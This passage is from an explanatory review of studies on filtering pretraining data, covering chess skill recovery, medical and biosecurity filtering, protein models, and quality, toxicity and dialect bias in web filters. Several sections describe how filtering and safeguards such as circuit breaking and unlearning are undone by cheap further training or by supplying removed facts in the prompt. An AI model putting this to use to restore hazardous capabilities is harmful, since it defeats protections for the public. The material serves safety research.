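| 9.7 million | 77 million | 2.21 | 24% |
| 9.7 million | 145 million | 2.04 | 11% |
| 9.7 million | 619 million | 1.83 | 0.8% |
| 64 million | 97 million | 2.21 | 11% |
| 64 million | 193 million | 1.88 | 0.9% |
| 64 million | 644 million | 1.62 | 0.2% |

The percentages leave out the 50 preparatory steps that the researchers used to restart training, during which the loss on replies to check still did not count. Across all the chess runs, the training needed from the most advanced checkpoint (saved state of the model) was between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent. Including the preparatory steps raises it to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent.

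The skill returned quickly because the model had little left to learn. In a 64-million-parameter model, the probability of moves that ignored the check fell from 48 to 14 per cent over the first million tokens after the withheld examples returned, and most of that probability shifted to legal king moves. The model's most probable legal reply matched the player's about as often as before. The molecular model also recovered quickly, with the probability of the correct closing digit rising from 0.0004 to 0.36 after two training steps.

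A trained model might learn anything faster than a new one. To test this, the researchers scrambled the real rule by swapping move labels according to a fixed scheme, so that each reply to check became an unrelated move. New models needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either rule. Models that had already trained on the rest of the data needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

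One 9.7-million-parameter model learned the real rule with about 0.8 per cent of the tokens that a new model needs. The scrambled rule took 12.7 times as many, or about 10 per cent. General training had therefore reduced the tokens needed for even an arbitrary rule to about a tenth, and the further reduction to 0.8 per cent was specific to the real rules of chess.

A low score on a withheld skill was a poor guide to how much data a model would need to learn it. Marosi and Antal compared 207 cases in which a withheld skill was returned to a model that had scored close to the lowest level on it. Ranking the cases by score put 53 per cent of pairs in the right order of data needed, barely better than guessing. Ranking them by how well a model with the same background loss would have performed if it had trained on the skill put 85 per cent in the right order. For each unit of log odds by which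 that hypothetical model exceeded the required level, the amount of data needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in molecules.

Withholding the replies was still more durable than removing the skill later. The researchers suppressed the skill in chess models that had learned to answer checks, either by leaving the replies out of further training or by unlearning, which trains a model to do worse on chosen examples. Models that had never trained on the replies needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as these models to reach the required level from the same starting point. One kind of unlearned model recovered most of its competence within 12 training steps, even though training excluded the loss on every reply to check. In web text, the advantage of withholding was smaller and less consistent.

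### Capitals and the Rust programming language

Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models without the tokens that name a country's capital, then restored those tokens at six stages of training. They counted the skill as regained when a model gave the correct capital a probability of 0.20. When the tokens were restored at the last stage, the model needed 1.8 per cent as many tokens as a new model in one run and 1.1 per cent in the other. When they were restored at any of the three earliest stages, neither run reached the threshold before the test ended, at about 36 per cent of the tokens a new model needed. Learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true list from the last stage, but only 1.3 times as many from the start.

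The Rust experiment is closer to what developers do, because it removed whole documents. Documents about the programming language Rust made up about 0.2 per cent of the web text, and a filter removed 97 per cent of this material. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on the unfiltered text.

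The researchers continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens, which is 2.1 per cent of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed from the start of training to reach the same accuracy. But the filter had let through about as much Rust as 117 million tokens of ordinary web text contain, and including those tokens raises the figure to 28 per cent.

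The ability to write working programs took longer to recover than vocabulary did. The researchers had both models write 2,120 answers to Rust programming tasks and counted how many compiled, meaning that they could be translated into runnable programs.

| Tokens after Rust returned | Filtered model: answers that compiled | Unfiltered model: answers that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 45% |
| 31 million | 16% | not measured |
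| 126 million | 20% | 44% |
| 252 million | 29% | not measured |
| 500 million | 37% | 41% |

The filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in vocabulary after 40 million tokens, but its compile rate had hardly changed after 126 million. A measure based on predicting single words can therefore underestimate how much training a model needs to regain a capability. At the end, only 6.3 per cent of the filtered model's answers and 7.6 per cent of the unfiltered model's passed the tests.

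### Why filtering can look stronger and weaker at once

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text hurt larger models more, but that larger models needed a smaller share of their training tokens to undo the harm. Marosi and Antal explain both trends by the progress of a model trained on all the data. The harm is measured against that model, so it grows as that model improves. The share of tokens needed to regain a skill depends on how far the same model has passed a fixed level, so it shrinks as that model improves. Larger models usually make more progress, which strengthens both effects.

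Two other groups reported results relevant to the second trend, and both measured how much training a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one, instead of to reach a fixed level. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on web text with medical documents removed, then on medical papers. A model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, and one with 1.03 billion needed 0.10 million. Since the initial training used about 20 tokens per parameter, the tokens needed fell about twelvefold as a share of that training. The number of tokens fell by only about a quarter, and the computation needed rose about sevenfold because a larger model uses more computation per token. When the filter removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, the number of tokens needed rose slightly with model size, although the largest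 model also had a stricter filter.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. The damage grew with model size, as in the other studies, but unlike in those studies, so did the share of training tokens needed to repair it. All the models had trained on the same number of tokens, so a larger training total could not have lowered the share for larger models. Even so, repairing the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost less than $80 in computing time.

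These results support the claim that the gap widens as models grow. Whether larger models also need less training to regain the capability depends on the level they have to reach and on whether that training is measured in tokens, in computation or as a share of the model's training.

### From chess to filtered web text

Marosi and Antal published their results as a preprint in November 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated them or published a reply. Some of their main findings rest on very few runs, because they trained only one filtered Rust model with 7 billion parameters and one model of each size on chess games without a check.

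The largest models, with 7 billion parameters, were also trained on little text for their size. They saw fewer than 4 billion tokens, or less than one per parameter, while the Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion. If the amount of data needed to regain a skill keeps falling as training continues, a fully trained model of that size might need even less, but the experiments did not test this.

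Target thinning also differs from ordinary filtering because it keeps the withheld text in the model's input. In chess, this difference had little effect. When both methods left the same share of replies, removing whole games that contained a check caused 78 to 87 per cent as much delay as thinning, so hiding the text did not make the skill harder to learn.

Facts may behave differently from the rules of a game. In the capitals experiment, training ignored "Paris" when it came shortly after "France", but not "France" when it came after "Paris", so the model could still learn the link in the second direction. This may be why the true capitals returned much faster than the scrambled ones. A filter that removed every document about a country would remove the link in both directions.

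## Experiments that filter out a subject area

Developers sometimes want a model to know nothing about a whole subject, such as the parts of biology most useful for causing harm. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and a little of this training undoes most safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering the subject out of the pretraining data should prevent the model from learning it at all. Such a filter deletes much more than a single construction or one kind of chess move, so the remaining text may contain little that could substitute for what was deleted.

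### How a filter recognises a subject

The simplest filter is a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for biology related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on the subject, and kept 6,178 terms that each had at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms, and this caught 8.4 per cent of the web documents.

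A word list ignores context. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which can belong to medicine or to computer security. A classifier uses the surrounding text to score how likely each document is to belong to the subject, and developers discard the documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and, to save computation, used it only on documents that the word list had flagged. The whole filtering process added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

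A filter's recall is the share of target documents it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target. In one test, the word list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test documents were harder to classify than ordinary web text because they included many general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged.

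Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more of the target text but also more harmless text. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2 per cent of documents from the data for the last stage of pretraining, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 5 per cent.

Even a filter with high recall can leave a lot of text behind. If a subject makes up 1 per cent of a corpus of 500 billion tokens and the filter catches 98 per cent of it, 100 million tokens on the subject remain.

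### Whole documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a collection of educational web pages and tried to keep biology. They chose medicine because their models were too small to show measurable ability in dangerous subjects. Their definition of medicine included diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and viruses, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

About 77 per cent of documents in the collection contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in documents about other subjects.

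Filtering by token avoids much of this waste. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about a masked word by using it to predict the words that follow. Token removal, a stricter variant, replaces the word with a placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling single tokens by hand would be slow, so Rathi and Radford used about 600 features of an existing language model, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to medical topics. They labelled a token as medical if at least two features were strongly active, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs. In "insert the catheter", for example, the label should cover the whole phrase and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, and its predictions differed from the labels on about 11 per cent of tokens.

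To compare the methods, they trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced the models' performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced their performance on biology less.

### A model without medicine

In the main experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is the filtered model's training computation divided by this estimate. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document removal and more than 7,000 with token removal.

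In a series like this, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters after token removal, and one with 330 million after document removal. The slowdown measures how far behind the filtered model is, and greatly overstates how much more training it would need to catch up.

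Masking acts directly on the loss, so loss is not an entirely fair measure here. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not noticeably change scores in other subjects.

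They also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models' answers were four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct. A figure caption gives a factor of three for relevance and coherence, and up to 20 for correctness. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

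Missing data did not by itself lead the models to say they did not know. Some answers were repetitive or irrelevant, and others were fluent but false. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with loss masking associated both with temperatures below 0°C. It seems to have used the everyday meaning of "cold" as low temperature. Similarly, the chess models trained without replies to check often chose moves that would have been legal if there had been no check. The model trained with loss masking also described a blood clot in an artery as a type of infection.

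The results depended on accurate labels and on starting to filter early in training. When the researchers deliberately swapped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering that began 40 per cent of the way through training was about ten times less effective. A less accurate classifier could still work well with a low threshold for removing text, but this removed more harmless text and made the models worse at everything.

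### Training a model to refuse the missing subject

A developer may want the model to decline medical questions instead of guessing, but it may not be able to recognise a subject it has not learned. To test whether it can, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on refusals to health questions and normal answers to general instructions. They then gave the models new health questions and general instructions.

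The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse general instructions noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document removal did not learn to distinguish health questions from general instructions well, and refused both almost equally often, with slightly more refusals for health questions.

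Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn after token removal because the model only has to distinguish tokens it trained on from tokens it did not. To support this, they fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activity. The classifiers could distinguish medical from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in models trained with token filtering they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions as a whole, but would have difficulty training it to respond differently to two branches of medicine.

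This explanation may not apply to toxicity filtering, because most words in toxic text also appear in the harmless text the model trains on. Similarly, document removal may have worked less well because it left medical words scattered through other documents.

### Removing hazardous biology from a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens contained a larger share of scientific text and instructions. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data, repeating a little of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same.

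The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version in which they never showed the model the options together. They calculated the probability that the model gave to each answer and took the most probable one as its choice.

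Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in last stage | Target subject, options shown | Target subject, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
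| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. They did better with the options shown, possibly because the options still contained clues. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions, by giving one of them and the unfiltered model extra training on such questions. Both models' scores on the target subject rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

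The filters did not noticeably reduce general ability. The higher averages in some rows are weak evidence that filtering improves it, because they come mostly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by eight to ten points after the extra training on multiple-choice questions, so they may depend heavily on small changes in the data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the target subject, to make it harder for the models to learn the subject later. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised scores on questions about the subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to use clues in the questions.

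The study is a limited guide to released models because the researchers did not train their models as chatbots and tested them on knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a task. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

### What the remaining data still teach

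Some knowledge survives because the filter misses documents. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get through, as GPT-2 learned French. They saw no sign of this in their own models, where filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. But their models and those in *Deep Ignorance* were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

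A model might also infer a missing fact from documents that never state it. Rathi and Radford cite a 2024 paper by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues on how language models can infer hidden structure from scattered training data. Suppose a filter removes every page that gives the location of a company's head office. A model could still locate the office from pages that give its distance from three known cities. A subject classifier would have trouble catching those pages, because it identifies documents about the subject rather than documents that help a model infer facts about it.

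Neither study measured how many missing facts the models could infer. The near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that its models inferred few of the facts tested, though larger models might infer more.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models that provide another test of how much related data can help. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and different sets of viral proteins were left out of their training data. A public database lists the organism each protein comes from, so the researchers did not have to train a classifier to find the viral proteins.

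Filtering out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8 per cent of the sequences. In models with 650 million parameters, this raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats and hardly changed the loss on non-viral proteins. Filtering out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11 per cent of the sequences, yet it raised the loss by 0.102 nats. The wider filter removed about 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss 1.6 times as much.

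Training on the remaining proteins did little to make up for the missing ones. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families. Filtering also reduced how much larger models improved on viral proteins. One test scored how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, with 1 being perfect. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

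Permitted data helped in some tests. Further training on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of the original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. The study included only one training run for each model and filter, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can still use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if a user supplies that fact. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about the target subject from research paper abstracts. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was included. Finding an answer in a passage is a general reading skill that the models could learn from text on any subject.

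A model that can search the web could find the missing text in the same way. The researchers point out that a user who can search for the information does not need the model to find it, so the model may add little. A developer could even use this ability by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, partly made up for this weakness. It trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it processes text on the target subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking answered fewer questions correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the models further on the subject and supplied the abstract.

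### Later training

The most direct way to restore a model's knowledge of a filtered subject is to train it further on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the target subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer had undone such safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, one of these safeguards, but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

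Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing time, about what it cost to repair their own largest protein model. The data may be harder to obtain than the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and related document collections they used, which also covered other hazardous subjects, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

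Glarou and Jaggi tested whether negative examples could make filtering last longer. They interrupted ordinary training with occasional steps that made some of the filtered-out medical documents less probable, a method called suppression. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
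|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression raised the number of tokens needed to catch up about twentyfold. The comparison across sizes is not exact, because the researchers used weaker suppression and stricter token filtering for the largest model. Suppression damaged biology more than document filtering did, although it mostly harmed medicine. Every model still caught up, and even the 2.09 million tokens were only 0.01 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

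Suppression also makes the filter's mistakes more damaging. If the filter misses a medical document, the model trains on it as a positive example. If the filter wrongly removes a harmless document, that document may become a negative example, so the model loses useful text and also trains against it.

The recovery figures in the table are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel and cannot cover much of medicine, so the models probably recovered mainly by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, which a model is less likely to pick up from a small sample. In the Rust experiment, vocabulary also returned long before the ability to write working programs.

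### What developers disclose

Several developers have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. Rathi and Radford cite OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, Google's report on Gemma 3 and Meta's paper on Llama 3. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They found that, as of 2025, none of the statements they reviewed gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method or how it had tested the result.

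Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they left out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. A separate study found that training Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its abilities. But Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

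Outside researchers who test general models face the same problem. A chatbot may fail to answer questions about a subject because its developer filtered the training data, because later training taught it to refuse, or because it is too weak to have learned the subject. Access to the model's parameters makes it easier to rule out refusal, but it does not show which documents the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues released their code along with filtered and unfiltered versions of their model, so other researchers can measure the effect of the filter directly.

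## Experiments that filter web text for quality and toxicity

Filters for biology or medicine remove one subject and leave most other text alone. General web filters discard far more, removing pages that look badly written, repetitive or offensive. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection from the DataComp-LM project, keeps about 1 per cent of the Common Crawl web archive, as Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

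### How a quality classifier scores a page

A quality filter like the one for Olmo 3 starts from a small reference collection of text that developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and selected web pages. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, list these and other choices.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring method. Developers train a classifier on equal numbers of reference pages and ordinary web pages. They score each new page by the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference set, and keep the highest-scoring pages.

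If a type of page makes up a share r of the reference and a share w of the web, an ideal classifier scores it r/(r + w). In this invented example, the filter keeps pages that score above 0.6, and all types not listed score lower.

| Type of page | Share of reference | Share of web | Score | Share of filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 2% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Explanations | 8% | 2% | 0.80 | 95% |
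| News | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0% |

News is the most common of the three in the reference, but the filter removes it because it is just as common on the web. The filter keeps tutorials and explanations in their web ratio of 1 to 20, not the reference's ratio of 1 to 4. It therefore moves the target distribution towards the parts of the reference that are unusual on the web, and the result can differ greatly from the reference as a whole.

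Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect in models with 350 million parameters. They filtered a large web collection with five different references, always leaving enough text to train without repetition. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. But for four of those references, all except the ARC-Easy questions, the loss on the reference itself first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of the four, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the reference than a model trained on unfiltered text.

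To find out why, the researchers divided one reference into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy questions, which explains how a model could improve on the test while getting worse on the reference.

Another method, importance sampling, selects web text to match the reference as closely as possible. It gave a lower loss on the reference than the classifier did, but lower accuracy on the science questions when the reference was a general collection of questions and answers.

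Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether training on high-scoring pages makes a model better at predicting low-scoring ones. This can happen, because clean text may be easier to learn from. When they degraded text by shuffling its words, models trained on cleaner versions often predicted the shuffled text better than models trained on the shuffled text itself. They did not find this pattern when they sorted pages by quality score. A higher benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model is still good at predicting the kinds of page that the filter removed.

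### Gains and losses at moderate strength

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on data curated in different ways, then fine-tuned each one on the tasks used to test it. Removing the worst-scoring 9 per cent of C4, a 2019 collection of web text, raised the average score on question answering by 2.5 per cent. A stricter filter, which kept 46 per cent of the data, raised it by only 0.7 per cent. Removing the best-scoring pages instead lowered the score by 3.1 per cent.

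The effects of filtering on individual subjects were hard to predict from the classifier's scores. The classifier's reference text included books, yet every quality filter lowered performance on questions about books, by up to 6.7 per cent. The classifier gave academic and biomedical text low scores, but the mildest filter raised performance on questions in those areas by about 6 per cent.

The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao, which found that models trained on aggressively filtered data performed worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao argued that resemblance to the reference text is a poor measure of usefulness, so a filter that selects too strongly for resemblance can discard useful text.

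### When unfiltered text wins

Most comparisons of filters give each model a fixed amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues instead compared the best results achievable on each data set with any amount of training. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The last column gives approximate token counts.

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
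|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (adds deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each set, repeating the text as often as necessary. They measured the average loss on three collections: C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic texts.

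Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered sets, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models reached this point sooner. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but roughly similar.

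Two of the three test collections consist of filtered web pages, so the discarded text had helped the models predict the kind of text that filters keep. Because the DCLM-Baseline set's poor result could be explained by too little data, the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens from that collection. The unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

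### Adding text that is plainly bad

Mohri and colleagues next added two kinds of junk to the same sample. One was real web documents with their words in random order, and the other was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long.

Both kinds harmed the smallest models. At 330 million parameters, however, models trained with shuffled documents overtook those trained on the original sample after about 11 billion tokens, at every dose except the largest. That dose added eight times as much shuffled text as there was real text, and its loss was still falling when training ended. A shuffled document about France still contains "Paris" near "capital", so a model can learn which words occur together.

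The invented words contain no such information, and the gap they caused shrank as models grew. A larger model may have enough capacity to treat junk as a separate kind of text, so the junk hardly affects its predictions on other text. This does not help at the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. There, a model trained with twice as much shuffled text as real text lost its advantage.

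False statements in normal prose are a different matter, because a model cannot easily separate them from true ones. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple theory in which a model answers according to the share of relevant training text that supports each answer. Let p be the share that supports the correct answer, a the rate at which a filter keeps correct text, and b the rate at which it keeps incorrect text. Filtering then changes the loss on the correct answer by

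ln(p + (1 − p) × b/a).

If p = 0.9 and a filter keeps incorrect text half as often as correct text, the loss falls by about 0.05 nats. If the filter keeps incorrect text twice as often as correct text, the loss rises by about 0.10 nats. A filter that judges style could lower or raise the loss, because how well a page is written doesn't reliably show whether it is correct.

The researchers checked how common false statements were by searching Common Crawl for documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects, then having GPT-5 mini classify the documents. In astronomy, for example, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Most of the documents did neither. This was a brief check on subjects with distinctive vocabulary, so it gives little information about topics on which false claims are widespread.

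### The cost of using everything

The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows faster than the amount of text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook its RefinedWeb counterpart after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but needed about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as much training.

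Mohri and colleagues estimate from such measurements that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would become better than training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations. They put the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. One version of their calculation assumes four passes through the data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model trained that way would have about 170 trillion parameters.

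The estimate extends a trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. It also doesn't account for duplicates, which are more common in larger collections, or for the growing share of web text written by AI. The experiments did not include fine-tuning or preference training, and they measured prediction and benchmark scores, not whether the models wrote offensive text.

Today, computation is usually scarcer than web text. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining would cover only about 2.5 per cent of a 240-trillion-token collection, so a developer training at that scale must leave out most of the text with or without a filter. Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering still matters when computation is limited. Nait Saada and colleagues used small models and plentiful text, and found that selective data improved benchmark scores. Their results are compatible with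 those of Mohri and colleagues, because the value of a discarded page depends on whether the model would otherwise train on a better page or repeat one it has already seen.

### Whose language the filters remove

C4 excludes every document that contains any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how this filter affected different varieties of English. They assigned each document to the variety it most resembled, using a statistical model of dialect based on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data.

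| Variety of English | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The filter kept 58 per cent of documents in African American English and 93.8 per cent of those in White-aligned English. This lowered the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English documents by 38 per cent, although the list contained no rule about dialect. These categories describe a document's wording and do not identify its author. The problem seems to have persisted after C4. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that modern open training collections often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

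*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. One filter is a list of slurs, another is the list of sexual terms used to filter C4, and the other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The table gives the percentage of sentences that two of the filters flagged.

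| Sentences that mention | List of sexual terms | List of slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% |
| People who are not transgender | 48.5% | 5.7% |

The choice of filter affects how much text about each group is removed. The list of sexual terms also flagged 61.4 per cent of sentences that mention women and 47.3 per cent of those that mention men. It flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences that mention Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1 and 0.4 per cent.

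These rates are high partly because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which sentences each filter flags, but not how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary mention of a group from a training set.

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter flagged. One classifier, for instance, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the percentage would probably differ in a random sample. The students agreed in 85 per cent of cases.

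Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, which showed that filtering text based on words associated with an identity can make a model perform worse for the community with that identity.

### Less toxic output and weaker recognition

Developers filter toxic text out of training data to stop a model from producing insults, threats and obscenity. Longpre and colleagues scored documents with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments, and removed those above a chosen score. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity.

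Before the recognition test, the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive and inoffensive text. These labels did not fully make up for what the models had missed in pretraining. Models did best on the test when the filter had removed the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic ones.

Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity.

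| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The loss of data could explain part of the decline. But the kind of text removed must matter too, because a quality filter that kept a similar share of C4 (73 per cent) raised the average score by 1.2 per cent.

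Quality and toxicity filters can work against each other. Books scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources, so quality filtering made models more likely to write toxic text and slightly better at recognising it. When Longpre and colleagues removed all books from another training collection, their measure of toxic output fell by 6.2 per cent and recognition of toxic text fell by 1.3 per cent.

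A model might avoid toxic text because it is bad at producing it, or because it can recognize toxic text and has learned to choose harmless text instead. Filtering can only produce the first kind of avoidance, and the results on recognition suggest that it makes the second kind harder to learn. If so, a model that has seen toxic text should respond better to later training against producing it.

### Adding toxic text before correcting the model

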